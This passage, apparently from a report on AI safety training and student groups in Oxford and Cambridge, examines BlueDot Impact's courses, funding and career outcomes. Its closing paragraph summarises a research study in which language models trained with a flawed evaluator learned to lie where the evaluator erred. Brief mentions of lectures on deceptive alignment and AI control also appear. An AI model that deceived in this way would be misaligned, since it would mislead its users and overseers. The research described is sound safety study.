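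It is much worse at showing what the course caused. Participants overwhelmingly said that the course had been two to ten times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time, but they could only guess at the alternative. The 90 or 100 rejected applicants would have been a better comparison. Erwan admitted that the open-ended application form had led to inconsistent decisions, with some good candidates probably losing out because they wrote short answers, so some of those rejected must have closely resembled people who got in. Following both groups for two or three years would have given a rough idea of how many participants would have entered the field anyway.

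The comments give a better sense of how the course affected individuals. Without the course, one participant would probably have spent another year or two occasionally reading technical papers, with less idea of which ones mattered. Another had planned to leave a job around January 2022 to spend more time on AI safety, and found it easier to plan the exit with a regular time each week to think about it. In both cases the course seems to have sped up a process already under way. A third had been considering AI safety for five years and became much more certain that it was the wrong career, at least for the time being. That was useful to learn in seven weeks, though it would count against the course if success were measured by how many participants entered the field. The organisers picked these comments to show a range of views, so they don't show how common each experience was.

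The facilitators who replied thought that, on average, 1.5 people in their cohort were at least 80% likely to pursue a safety career. If the other cohorts were similar, about 50 people across the course met that threshold. These estimates were also forecasts, made by people who had volunteered to help the field grow.

Little of this concerns British students specifically. The course came out of the Cambridge student scene, but most of its participants and facilitators that summer lived outside the UK, so fewer than 100 of the 196 people involved can have been students at British universities. The real number was probably much lower, since participants were aged 16 to 41, with a median age of 24, and some had jobs.

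### Two early objections

Some people already working in AI safety doubted that the course was needed. They had entered the field by reading the original papers and posts and working out the arguments for themselves, and they thought anyone serious could do the same. Bernardi partly agreed, accepting that someone willing to reason through the problem from first principles was likely to make a good researcher, and that there was little sense in teaching large numbers of people who would have so few places to go afterwards.

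He nevertheless thought that a course would help even the strongest candidates. Putting together a syllabus takes a long time, and the people best suited to the work have many other uses for that time. They might also miss the most important ideas, since someone browsing a forum wouldn't necessarily find them. The field would eventually need many more people than the few willing to put together their own syllabus. Laying out the existing work in one place would also make it easier for outsiders to criticise it or notice what was missing.

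Bernardi's argument about time is the most convincing, and fits both his own four years and what participants said. But it also partly supports the critics, because if the best people would have entered the field anyway, the course mostly just brought them in sooner. His argument about numbers depends on the people in the middle, who were capable of useful work but would have given up on the forum. The 2021 survey cannot show how many of them there were.

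The other objection was that the course could do harm by drawing attention to how powerful AGI might be, which could inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi considered this a reasonable worry at the time, when few people thought AGI was within reach. But he replied that most applicants had expressed a genuine interest in safety, not just in what such systems could do. He added that the news was full of AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so any attention the course drew to it was minor by comparison.

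Neither reply fully settles the matter. Applicants to a safety course have an obvious reason to say they care about safety, and even people who sincerely care about it can end up making AI systems more capable, especially since the same skills are useful for both. ChatGPT's release made the course less risky from then on, but could not justify a decision made in 2021. Bernardi acknowledged that the replies had not satisfied everyone, and said the organisers had judged the benefits worth the risk.

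### How other groups copied it

The course spread easily because the organisers had planned for it. The pilot had trained group leaders who could then teach the syllabus, and after the summer Ngo published it for anyone to use. Groups wanting to run their own version could ask Cambridge for its guides and a call with the organisers. Those with less time could advertise the Cambridge online course to their own students, and the advertising took a couple of hours at most.

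In the first half of 2022, at least nine groups ran the technical course locally, including groups at Oxford, Cambridge, six American universities and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The best figures come from Georgia Tech, where the effective altruism group taught 33 people between February and April. About 30 of them had had no previous contact with the group, and about 15 planned afterwards to work on AI safety. If these figures are right, a course on AI could reach students whom a general effective altruism fellowship had missed. This is a stronger result than anything in the Cambridge survey, because these students had not searched online for an AI safety course. However, the group's own organisers did the counting, and the figure of 15 records only what students planned to do.

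The Georgia Tech group attracted students partly by advertising cutting-edge research in deep learning and giving a free book to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. A guide to starting such groups suggested leaving the words "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity to seem more mainstream. This probably helped recruitment, but it weakens Bernardi's first reply to the worry about doing harm. Students who sign up because they find deep learning exciting are more likely to want to build powerful AI than people who apply because they are worried about it. Organisers had to hope the readings would change these students' minds.

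Groups adapted the syllabus. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List* gave Cambridge all the credit, but spread the material on possible catastrophes over two weeks and set the same optional exercises in both. Columbia University Effective Altruism instead wrote its own syllabus, and let participants leave without embarrassment after the second week so that those who remained would have a good discussion. The course also reached Imperial College London, where Walker completed it with a reading group and then published notes on the readings in *AI Safety Fundamentals*.

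By October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) was recommending the course to university groups, noting that experts had created it and that it assumed no prior knowledge. It also pointed organisers to a version in which participants did all the reading during a weekly two-hour session. This was a sensible change for students with other work to do. Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, wrote that the standard course took about 30 hours over eight weeks, much of it spent reading alone, and a participant who had not done the reading could contribute little to the discussion.

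The approach is still in use at MIT, where MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no work outside the meetings. Its syllabus still has separate sessions on outer and inner alignment, but it also covers how fast AI systems are improving and what evidence there is that they are misaligned. Ngo had much less to offer his readers on these two topics in 2021.

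## How the course became BlueDot Impact and where its graduates went

The Cambridge organisers received 450 applications for the second round of the alignment course, in early 2022, and offered places to 342 people, about twice as many as they had accepted the summer before. Jamie Bernardi had meant to keep up his own research alongside the teaching, but the courses soon took most of his time. In August 2022 he, Dewi Erwan and Will Saunter, another graduate of his Cambridge college, founded BlueDot Impact to run the courses.

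### From a Cambridge office to San Francisco

Bernardi (2023) recalls in *Jamie Bernardi* that a philanthropic foundation gave the founders a seed grant. This was probably the $2,009,000 that Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists under June 2022. In its early publicity, BlueDot Impact described itself as a spin-out of Cambridge Effective Altruism. It is unrelated to BlueDot, the Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases.

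The split changed whom the team tried to reach. A student group has to interest people who have never thought about AI risk, whereas the founders of BlueDot Impact wanted people who already cared about a problem and had useful skills but needed support to change career. At first, this audience still included students. For the course that began in February 2023, BlueDot Impact most wanted software engineers and students of technical subjects, though it expected a quarter to a half of participants to come from other backgrounds.

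BlueDot moved to London in 2023 and added courses on AI governance and biosecurity. That year it also taught British policymakers who were working on AI regulation. In 2026 it moved its headquarters to San Francisco. BlueDot says that by November 2026 it had trained more than 10,000 people, raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants. Most of its 20 staff work in San Francisco or London, and it plans to have 50 within a year.

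BlueDot Impact now offers four main courses, all free and online: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. Most people begin with AGI Strategy, and complete newcomers can first take a 90-minute introduction. The organisation also runs in-person programmes and makes four kinds of grant. Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 pay for a project or an event. The other three range from $20,000 to $200,000 and go to people leaving a job to enter the field, people starting a new project, and journalists or other creators.

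BlueDot Impact began making grants on this scale only very recently. Around spring 2026, it announced in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* a total smaller than a single large career grant. Most of the $12.6 million must therefore have come from the larger schemes. If no grant exceeded the current $200,000 maximum, BlueDot has made at least 63 grants.

The organisation has also started looking for founders. In late 2025, BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* estimated that about 2,000 people were working full-time on AI safety and that 100,000 would be needed by 2030. Existing employers could hardly absorb that many, which may be why BlueDot wanted to help people start organisations as well as join them. It had launched AGI Strategy alongside a $1 million fund and attracted 15 founders who had each previously raised at least $1 million. It was also trying to recruit an experienced entrepreneur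 to build stockpiles of protective masks for a pandemic.

### Conflicting totals

BlueDot has grown so fast that its published figures often disagree. Its mid-2025 job advert, which survives as PCDN's *Senior AI Governance Specialist*, and a summary on its website a year later give nearly the same number of people trained.

| Date | People trained | Money raised | Staff | Where the figures appear |
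|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Over 5,000 | $10M from Open Philanthropy | 5 | Job advert reposted by PCDN |
| Late 2025 | No total given | $34M | 5 | Blog post by BlueDot Impact |
| Spring 2026 | Over 7,000 | No total given | No total given | Jobs-site profile of BlueDot Impact |
| July 2026 | Over 5,000 | $35M | No total given | Website summary by BlueDot Impact |
| November 2026 | Over 10,000 | $71M | 20 | "About us" page of BlueDot Impact |

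The July 2026 count was almost certainly out of date. BlueDot Impact's yearly figures of 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024 add up to 4,800, which fits the total of about 5,000 in mid-2025. The 2022 figure is harder to explain. BlueDot links it to the launch of its first AI safety course, but the organisers made only 342 offers for the alignment course that year, before BlueDot existed. The 400 may include people on another course.

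After the 2022 grant, Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* lists £300,000 (about $389,000), and Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists £3,867,018 over two years (nearly $5 million). The three grants total about $7.4 million, less than the $10 million in the advert. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, a later copy of the funder's notice, adds that the amount of the 2024 grant changed in February 2025. An increase of about $2.6 million would explain the difference.

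In 2025 BlueDot raised another $25 million, which roughly accounts for the $34 million total it reported late that year. The total rose to $71 million in 2026, but BlueDot's timeline has no entry for the increase. It is unclear how much of the $71 million BlueDot has received or spent, so dividing it by 10,000 participants would not give the cost of training one person.

### How the courses changed

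In 2022 the curriculum was a fixed list of readings, with a few open-ended questions for each discussion. The organisers had trouble finding enough good facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people they knew. They asked facilitators to fill in a form recording attendance at each session, but most of the time nobody did. Two people spent two weeks assessing applications, and one then worked full-time for three months on logistics.

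By early 2024, BlueDot Impact had replaced most of this. It recruited Teaching Fellows through a trial in which they ran a mock discussion. They worked half-time to full-time and led five to ten courses each, which gave them more practice than a volunteer who led one group for a term. Participants logged in to each session so that their attendance was recorded, and they ticked off and rated the readings. Staff used the ratings to revise the curriculum, and they broke up cohorts with poor attendance so that committed participants were not left with nobody to talk to.

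Software assessed applicants against set criteria, collected their free times and put them into cohorts. Logistics now took about a fifth of one person's time. But the automation seems to have had limits. In spring 2026 the recruiter Jack & Jill advertised for a *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, someone willing to get through more than 100 applications a day while building systems to replace the manual work.

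The courses also became shorter. The early 2023 alignment course took roughly 48 hours over 12 weeks, including a four-week project. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* takes 25 hours, spread over either five days or five weeks, and its *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Someone with a job can take a week's leave and finish a course, and BlueDot can start new groups more often. But participants have less time to think between sessions or to get to know one another.

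Project work is now a separate 30-hour course in which an expert mentors participants every week. Participants in 2021 had asked for this kind of help. Current participants have to apply again to get it, and those who do are probably more motivated than those who don't.

At least some of the courses have become harder to get into. The organisers accepted 76% of applicants in 2022. By March 2025, BlueDot was accepting 28% for its alignment course and 47% for governance. A more selective course should produce more people with safety jobs even if the teaching stays the same.

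### Where the 2022 participants were two years later

BlueDot Impact's most detailed evidence on careers comes from the 2022 alignment course. Applicants supplied a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their AI safety experience and career plans. BlueDot judged from this information that 18 of the 342 people offered places were already working on AI safety.

In January 2024 BlueDot surveyed the alumni. Staff also checked LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs that each person's work was motivated by AI safety. They concluded that 123 people were doing such work roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37% of the 342 alumni, though it is 36%.

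Subtracting the original 18 leaves 105 entrants, about a third of the 324 people who had not already been working in the field. If any of those 18 had since left AI safety, there were more than 105 entrants.

| Group | People | Share of the 342 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Already in safety work when accepted | 18 | 5% |
| In safety work in early 2024 | 123 | 36% |
| Entrants | 105 | 31% |
| Entrants who had already wanted a safety career | 85 | 25% |
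| Entrants who had expressed no interest in one | 20 | 6% |

The search would miss someone who worked for a government, kept no public profile and ignored the survey. It could also include people whose work was motivated by safety but mainly served some other purpose, or who had no funding for it. BlueDot's write-up includes neither a list of jobs nor the survey's response rate, so it is hard to know how many borderline cases there were.

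Using offers as the denominator is cautious because it includes everyone who dropped out. But attendance records were so poor that some of the 123 may have gone to one session or none and found their jobs in some other way.

### Would the 20 have entered anyway?

BlueDot compared what the 20 had planned in January 2022 with what they later did, and read their survey answers. It judged that most of them would not have been working in AI safety without the course, but at the end of the same write-up it counted all 20.

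The evidence for this is better than anything from the 2021 round because applicants wrote down their plans before the course rather than recalling them afterwards. The 20 had not claimed any interest in a safety career, even though doing so might have helped them get a place, so they probably had no firm plan to enter the field.

Some of the 20 had intended to pursue a different career, while others had not done any career planning, and BlueDot does not say how many were in each group. A second-year student with no plans might well have ended up in AI safety even without the course, after reading a book or talking to a friend. All 20 were already interested enough in the subject to apply for a long course on it.

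ChatGPT came out between the applications and the survey, and brought AI risk to much wider attention. Some people who had no thought of a safety career in January 2022 would have considered one by 2024 without any course. When BlueDot asked whether the course had helped, they might sincerely have credited it with a change that had several causes.

On the other hand, BlueDot may have underestimated the course's effect on the remaining 85. It assumes they would have entered the field anyway and that the course only helped them find good roles sooner. But their plans were tentative, and some presumably overstated how firm they were. Many people who intend to change career never do. If a quarter of the 85 would have given up without the course, that would add about 21 counterfactual entrants and double BlueDot's figure.

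A true figure of 10 or 40 would therefore not be surprising. A comparison with the 108 applicants who received no offer could have narrowed the range. If a fifth of them had entered the field by 2024, for example, compared with a third of those who got places, the difference would be about 40 people. Even this would probably overstate the course's effect, since the organisers presumably chose the stronger candidates. BlueDot now uses set criteria, so it could run a better test by following up applicants who fell just above and just below the cut-off.

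### What an entrant cost

At roughly £440 a student, 342 places cost £150,480, or about £1,430 for each of the 105 entrants. The cost per counterfactual entrant is about £7,500 if there were 20 of them, about £10,000 if "most of the 20" meant 15 people, and about £3,800 if there were 40.

These sums are small compared with a researcher's annual salary. Even at £10,000 per person, the course would have been a cheap way to bring people into a field that badly needed them, provided they did useful work.

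BlueDot does not break down the £440. Facilitators' pay was probably a large part of it, since the organisers had offered each facilitator £800 for this round. With one facilitator per six participants, that would come to about £46,000, or 30% of the total. It is unclear whether the £440 also covers office space or the time Richard Ngo spent on the syllabus.

The participants' own time is missing. At 30 hours each, they would together have spent more than 10,000 hours on the course, about six years of full-time work for one person. Much of that time came from people who never entered the field, although some of them may have found the course worthwhile for other reasons.

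The calculation also leaves out the cost of other steps into AI safety work. Effective altruism groups had probably introduced many of these people to the field, at the groups' own expense. After the course, some will have needed a research fellowship or a grant before anyone would hire them. If a person needed other steps as well as the course, £7,500 covers only part of the cost of their career change. BlueDot's career transition grants now start at $20,000, about twice that amount.

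The cost per entrant also leaves out the benefit of people starting safety work sooner. If the course brought each of the 85 people in six months earlier, the field gained over 42 years of work at about £3,500 a year, even if nobody else benefited. The six months is only an illustration, because BlueDot does not estimate how much time the course saved. The cost per entrant is also not adjusted for how good people were at the work or what they gave up to do it. Someone who left a promising career in pandemic prevention was a smaller gain to the world than someone who left an advertising job that bored them.

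### The claim that a quarter find impactful roles

BlueDot Impact now states on its home page that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course", without explaining how it arrived at the figure.

The apparent improvement on 2022, when it took two years for 31% of the people offered places to enter the field, may come from a change in what is measured. The new percentage covers only graduates, so people who drop out no longer count against it. It also includes biosecurity courses, and "impactful roles" could cover many jobs outside AI safety. Someone who moves from one safety job to another within six months might count as a success, whereas the 2022 study set aside people who were already in the field. BlueDot also does not say how many of the 25% would have found such a role anyway.

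It is implausible that a quarter of all 10,000 graduates, or 2,500 people, went into AI safety. BlueDot estimated in late 2025 that about 2,000 people worked full-time in the field, and still puts the number at no more than a few thousand, so its graduates would make up most of the field. The 25% may apply to a smaller group, such as recent graduates who answered a survey, or include many jobs in other fields.

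An earlier figure has a similar problem. In mid-2025, BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* stated that around 1,000 of about 5,000 people trained were in "high-impact jobs". That 20% includes people who had the job before they took the course, and by then BlueDot's students included people already working in policy and at AI companies. The 2022 study is smaller, but it is far more useful than either of the newer figures for estimating how many people the courses brought into AI safety.

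### What remains for British students

BlueDot still employs people in London, and its alumni work at the UK AI Security Institute. But none of its main courses is specifically for British students, or for students at all. In July 2026, BlueDot described its courses as for "professionals worldwide". Its startup studio preferred experienced entrepreneurs to people early in their careers. A Cambridge undergraduate can apply for a free place on the same terms as an engineer in Brazil, though the engineer may well be the stronger candidate.

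Student groups can still use BlueDot's curriculum without waiting for BlueDot to admit anyone. In November 2026, for example, AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* offered it to 10 to 12 people over five Monday evenings, with its own facilitator and three hours of discussion each evening. OAISI already directs beginners in Oxford to BlueDot's material. Providing this material is probably the most important thing BlueDot now does for British students, though local groups still have to find the students, keep them coming and help them afterwards.

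BlueDot's published results do not separate British students from everyone else. The 2022 study does not break down its 105 entrants by country, university, or whether they were students or had jobs, so it is unknown how many were at a British university or at Cambridge.

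## Recruiting through AI societies and safety hubs

The organisers of the 2021 Cambridge course advertised it mainly on AI safety mailing lists and through effective altruism groups, and a computer science student could easily have no contact with either. *AI safety university groups* (2022), a guide for people thinking of starting one, says that the vast majority of students, even those interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety. It also suggests that "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to computers to the average computer science student.

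The introductory fellowship run by effective altruism groups did not reach AI until the sixth week, and students who found longtermism unconvincing might have left by then. People can worry about AI without accepting longtermism, for example because they expect dangerous systems within their own lifetimes. Organisers who recruited students by starting with AI could leave out the moral philosophy.

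In mid-2022 there were more than 80 effective altruism groups at universities, but the guide's author knew of only 16 student groups with substantial AI safety activities. By November there were about 30. The original 16 included groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Warwick, Imperial College London and the London School of Economics. All of these except Oxford's were effective altruism groups.

Imperial's experience suggests that a group's name mattered less than one might think. Its effective altruism group ran a weekly reading group on AI safety papers for 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in computing and AI, and gave away more than 100 books. Like the group at Georgia Tech, it reached AI students by offering something about AI. The guide's author also thought that a separate AI safety club helped with marketing but did not matter much overall.

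### Oxford's launch inside an AI society

In January 2022, Oxford's organisers founded a group for technical AI safety inside OxAI, the university's existing AI society, and called it the OxAI Safety Hub, a name separate from effective altruism. (*Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* gives only the month, but a forum digest from September 2022 links to it, which confirms the year.) OxAI has at some point had more than 2,000 followers from across the university, so the new group had an existing audience to draw on. The hub was less independent of effective altruism financially, since Open Philanthropy funded it under a programme for growing the effective altruism community.

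Over the following months the group held nine talks, each attended by 24 to 73 people. According to its surveys, an average of 69% of the audience came from science and technology subjects. It also ran AGI Safety Fundamentals, with 65 sign-ups across 11 cohorts. The organisers concluded that they had reached a much larger technical audience than earlier outreach about effective altruism or longtermism had, and that it was surprisingly easy to interest people in AI safety without mentioning either. They did not publish figures for the earlier outreach, so it is hard to say how much larger the audience was.

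The course attracted a less technical crowd than the talks. Only 57% of those who signed up had a background in science or technology, and about 28 people did not. That is a lot for a group whose stated aim was to increase the number and quality of technical people going into AI safety research, though some of the 28 may have been well suited to governance work.

At least two participants in that summer's machine learning bootcamp at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California, had never encountered AI safety or effective altruism before they came to the Oxford group's events in the spring. The group seems to have been their starting point, whereas most participants in the Cambridge course had already been leaning towards a safety career. It is unknown whether either of the two later took a job in the field. They might also have become interested a little later without the group,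 since ChatGPT came out that November.

The organisers later added a notice to their account saying that they no longer endorsed everything in it and had "changed our objectives and thinking significantly". They also made private the longer document that set out their reasoning. They did not specify which parts they no longer endorsed, though even in the original version they were reconsidering their aim of producing more technical researchers. There is no particular reason to doubt the attendance figures, but the founders' earlier recommendation is not enough reason for other groups to copy the model.

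The organisers already thought that advertising to people interested in AI had reduced the diversity of thought at their events, because it attracted people who like AI. Such people may be slow to ask whether anyone should build very powerful systems at all. Effective altruism groups have a similar problem, since their members may be slow to ask whether AI deserves so much of their attention.

### Too many talks for too many audiences

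A later organiser, who ran the group for a year while it was still part of OxAI, kept most of the founders' programme, including the weekly talks. Following an existing plan was easier than designing a new one, and the organiser assumed that cleverer people had already worked out what to do. In hindsight this was a mistake, because few people had tried many approaches to building an AI safety group, especially at Oxford.

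One problem was that the organiser wanted the group to appeal to philosophers, social scientists, economists, engineers and theoretical computer scientists all at once. This was too much for a small team of students, and the group served many audiences fairly badly when it could have served one very well. For example, a weekly talk with enough detail to be worthwhile for the computer scientists will probably lose the economists.

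The talks also took a lot of work, and the organiser came to think they had not been worth it, since most of the keenest members were very happy to come to socials without a talk. Two or three talks, followed by more socials, would have been enough. The group continued the full series partly because it had already put so much into it, and partly because it had never decided what result would make it stop. The organisers collected attendance figures and feedback all year, but without a threshold to compare them to, they were only left vaguely dissatisfied.

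The founders had also found that much of the value of their talks seemed to come from the friendly socials afterwards. But the keenest members are not well placed to judge whether a group needs talks, because they have already joined. A first-year who knows nobody there has a better reason to go to a talk on an interesting subject than to a party full of strangers. The later organiser accepted this, and thought Oxford needed more than one introductory talk because the first term is so busy that students often miss events in the first two weeks. Organisers could save time later in the year, when most of the students who were going to join had done so.

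The organiser's wider advice was to start from what the team enjoyed and did well. Reading groups, co-working and research sprints were fun to run, while logistics, talks and very general introductory socials were stressful. This seems sensible for volunteers who are also studying for degrees, though a group that keeps its regulars busy this way could become hard for newcomers to find. The organiser also warned that the advice might suit only similar people, and had not checked it with the rest of the team.

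### OAISI's shorter course and smaller meetings

OAISI, which the Oxford team became in 2024, has arranged its programme much as that organiser recommended, though not necessarily because of the advice. Three speakers gave its introductory talks at the beginning of October. That term it also ran a Strategy Fellowship on how people in AI safety should decide what to work on. Early in 2025 it provisionally replaced this with the six-week course it announced in *AI Safety Fellowship HT25* (HT is Hilary term, January to March).

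Because the course drew people from different backgrounds, OAISI split them into technical and governance tracks halfway through. In the first half, everyone studied the general case for worrying about advanced AI, which an economist and an engineer can discuss on equal terms. A place in the first half did not guarantee one in the second, so OAISI could choose people for the tracks after seeing them in discussion, and anyone who had lost interest could leave at the halfway point.

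With no homework, the course took 12 hours, about half as long as the 2021 Cambridge course. OAISI paid facilitators by the hour, let them take on one half or both, and asked them to bring snacks and printed readings. Participants can't have read as much this way, but they had all just read the same thing.

OAISI wanted applicants who were already concerned about extreme risks from AI, but also people with a technical or policy background who wanted to evaluate the case for working on those risks. That at least left participants room to decide against it. On its website, OAISI directs people who disagree with the case to discussions of common objections and offers to talk about any other doubts.

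Students who wanted more could apply to smaller meetings. Researchers discussed new technical work over dinner at a roundtable every Monday evening. Members interested in policy had their own roundtable on alternate Tuesdays, according to OAISI's *Governance Roundtable*. OAISI's 2025 reading group on AI control (keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are trying to) filled up. On Thursday evenings in term, students could work on projects in the computer science department, with pizza and a list of ideas for anyone without a project.

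By the summer of 2025 only the technical roundtable was still running, though OAISI planned to bring back the Thursday sessions in the autumn. An OAISI calendar, apparently for spring 2026, lists three pizza picnics, two pub socials and two drop-in sessions for people applying to summer programmes in AI safety, but no talks. This was probably exam season, so the rest of the year may have looked different. The drop-ins are a good idea because they take the organisers only an afternoon and help students at the point where many would otherwise put off applying. OAISI was also preparing the fourth round of its own two-week bootcamp.

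New students do not have to wait for an event. OAISI's *Get Involved!* recommends the group's weekly mailing list first, and invites people to have a coffee, a walk or a call with its programme manager. These conversations resemble EA Oxford's one-to-ones, except that the cause, AI safety, is already chosen. The two communities still overlap, and OAISI's president for 2025–26 especially welcomes people from effective altruism, policy and less technical backgrounds.

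### CAISH's courses and membership

CAISH began with much the same material as the Oxford group. In its first year, which began in September 2022, Erlebach ran introductory reading groups based on the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, along with supervised research projects and two bootcamps.

CAISH soon had a separate course for students interested in policy, the AI Safety Policy Fellowship. This six-week reading group ran from early February to mid-March, probably in 2024, with cohorts of five to eight. Its topics included very rapid economic growth driven by AI, how to stop dangerous systems from spreading, and compute governance (regulating AI through the chips it needs). Past participants had included undergraduates and graduate students in law, economics, AI ethics and technology policy, and a few people with technical backgrounds. CAISH paid the facilitators for two hours a week and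 gave them dinner.

In early 2025 CAISH brought both audiences into a single, more demanding programme, described in its *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*. Participants first attended one to three introductory workshops and completed assignments. Those who did well enough went on to a set of workshops and lectures by academics and professionals, some involving programming and others policy. They chose which to attend and had to go to at least four to complete the programme. CAISH called the two stages "Context Loading" and "Inference Time", after steps in running a language model.

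The Fast Track took three to five hours a week for six weeks. It was open to students, academics and working professionals, such as civil servants and software engineers, and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) could sometimes pay for the train from London. People who completed it were therefore not necessarily Cambridge students. CAISH's student union listing still names the programme as one of its main activities.

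| Programme | Date | Time required | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford's AGI Safety Fundamentals | 2022 | About 4 hours a week in the standard version | Rolling applications |
| CAISH's policy fellowship | Probably early 2024 | 2 hours a week of discussion for 6 weeks | Not known |
| OAISI's AI Safety Fellowship | Early 2025 | 2 hours a week for 6 weeks | On entry and again after week 3 |
| CAISH's Fast Track | Early 2025 | 3–5 hours a week for 6 weeks | On entry and again after the first workshops |

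Applicants for CAISH membership had to show a good knowledge of AI safety, and completing the introductory fellowship was one way to do so. According to CAISH's *Membership Application*, members read papers with visiting researchers, had priority for desks in the Meridian office and for places on research programmes, and got early invitations to a winter weekend of talks and discussion. This gave students a reason to finish the fellowship. It also reserved the time of established researchers, CAISH's most valuable resource, for people who could follow the conversation, which Jamie Bernardi's open discussion group in 2020 had been unable to do.

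CAISH also offers easier ways to get involved. Meridian's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* describes CAISH's weekly social in autumn 2025 as open to students, researchers and professionals, with newcomers always welcome. On the same calendar, Meridian listed EA Cambridge's socials and its weekly co-working in the Meridian office, so a student who came for one group was likely to hear about the other. Harrison, as co-director, also advertised for a new colleague on the EA Forum and suggested sharing the advert with local effective altruism groups.

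That autumn, students could also learn about AI risk in a university lecture course. *Language Models and Intelligent Agentic Systems*, from the university's Centre for Data-Driven Discovery (C2D3), describes the second edition of a series of 16 lectures for people who had taken an introductory course in machine learning or statistics. C2D3 produced the series with Meridian Cambridge, which later put recordings online. The first seven lectures explain how language models work and how engineers turn them into agents that can carry out long tasks. The next four cover ways these agents can go wrong, including deceptive alignment, and the last five include the risks of advanced AI and methods for controlling it. Students therefore approached AI risk through engineering instead of ethics, which is probably a better introduction for someone who came to learn about language models.

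In 2026 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub used a similar approach to recruit at Oxford for MARS. In a notice to the Mathematical Institute's students, it highlighted projects that it thought would interest mathematicians, including one that used category theory, an abstract branch of algebra. EA Oxford's notice that January had appealed to the students' rigorous thinking rather than offering them mathematics to work on. A student could apply to MARS because a problem looked beautiful and start to care about its purpose only afterwards.

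### What attendance figures say about careers

No participant totals are available for OAISI's 2025 fellowship or CAISH's Fast Track, so the clearest count for an introductory course run by either city's safety groups is still the 65 people who signed up in Oxford in 2022. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2025) shared its building with more than 100 researchers, technologists and founders, but they worked on biosecurity and other problems as well as AI safety, and many were presumably well past the introductory stage.

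Even good attendance figures don't show how many different people came. The nine Oxford talks could have reached as few as 73 people, if everyone at the smaller talks also went to the largest, or as many as 608, if nobody came twice and all but one of the talks were nearly as full as the largest. The number is harder to estimate for socials, because a successful one brings the same people back every week. For the course, 65 people signed up, but the organisers did not report how many finished.

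Estimating how many sign-ups led to careers requires another guess. If the 65 behaved like participants in effective altruism fellowships, of whom perhaps 2–10% stay involved afterwards, one to seven would have kept up an interest, and fewer would have found a job. If they behaved like the people BlueDot offered places on its 2022 alignment course, about 20 would have been newly working in AI safety two years later. The lower figures seem more likely for a local course that attracted many complete beginners, but the attendance records are not enough to confirm this.

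Groups elsewhere have had the same difficulty. UBC AI Safety's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that the founders of the group, at the University of British Columbia, hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety. In their first year, more than 30 people came to the average event and more than 50 took part in programmes. The organisers were unsure how they had affected anyone's career, but judged from limited evidence that the effect was "significant but not huge". They had expected recruitment to be the hard part, but it was much easier than getting interested students to act.

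Rapid growth can even create problems that a count of sign-ups would miss. In 2022 a weekly reading group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students grew in three months into two large organisations, HAIST at Harvard and MAIA at MIT. The groups later thought they had concentrated too much on introductory courses and too little on engineering practice and advanced reading groups for experienced members. MAIA also lost many of its participants, perhaps because it had started too late in the term.

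Sign-ups are still useful for judging publicity. A group can use them to compare a notice to mathematicians with a stall at the freshers' fair, and the share of newcomers gives some idea of whom the usual channels miss. To learn about careers, a group would have to follow people up, as BlueDot did after its 2022 course. CAISH is well placed to do this because it takes applications for membership and keeps in touch with past members, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. It has not published how many members it has had in total, so the share who take such jobs cannot be calculated from public information. Because members must know a good deal about AI safety before they join, even a high share would reveal little about what happens to students who come to an event for the first time.

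## Research projects, bootcamps and summer fellowships

Someone who has finished a reading course can explain deceptive alignment, but an employer will want to know whether they can test a model for it, and few students have had the chance to learn how. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) called hands-on engineering experience a "massive bottleneck" for people starting a career in AI safety in *ARENA 2.0*. Participants in ARENA, their six-week London bootcamp, said their undergraduate courses had not covered transformers, the design behind modern language models.

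Supervisors are also scarce. A beginner's first project often goes wrong in ways an experienced researcher would spot in minutes, but the field has few such researchers and they have their own work to do. The programmes in Oxford and Cambridge therefore try to limit how much expert time each student needs. Some leave students to help one another between meetings, while others hire teaching assistants or research managers.

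### Student teams and an hour a week

The founders of Oxford's AI safety group called their student research projects "Labs". In each one, an expert supervised a team of students for about an hour a week. If four students each put in ten hours a week, that hour of supervision supports 40 hours of research. The founders thought the model worked well for training students and producing research, though they did not say how many teams took part or finished. In an hour, a supervisor can tell a team that its question is too broad but probably can't find the mistake in its code, so the model must work best for students who can already program.

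Oxford GAP used a similar format for policy. Teams of two to five people spent five to ten hours a week on a short project, such as working out which standards or regulations might reduce harms from AI.

A programme that AI Safety Hub ran in the summer of 2023, also called Labs, is much better documented. Its 22 participants worked in five teams for 12 weeks, some of them full-time. They were unpaid because the organisers were short of money, although Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* records a grant of £37,359 to match students with mentors. A more senior researcher supervised each team, AI Safety Hub managed the projects, and the aim was to write a paper in the style of a machine learning conference.

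One team, supervised by Francis Rhys Ward, studied whether language models can deceive. The team trained models using an evaluator that made systematic mistakes, and the models learned to lie because the evaluator rewarded it. Larger models learned to lie only in the cases the evaluator got wrong. A false statement is only a lie if the speaker doesn't believe it, so the team also devised a test of what the models believed, and found that they did not always believe their false statements. The team acknowledged that it had assumed the models were not self-aware, whereas deceptive alignment probably requires self-awareness. The participants still did most of a researcher's work by designing an experiment, running it and identifying its limits.

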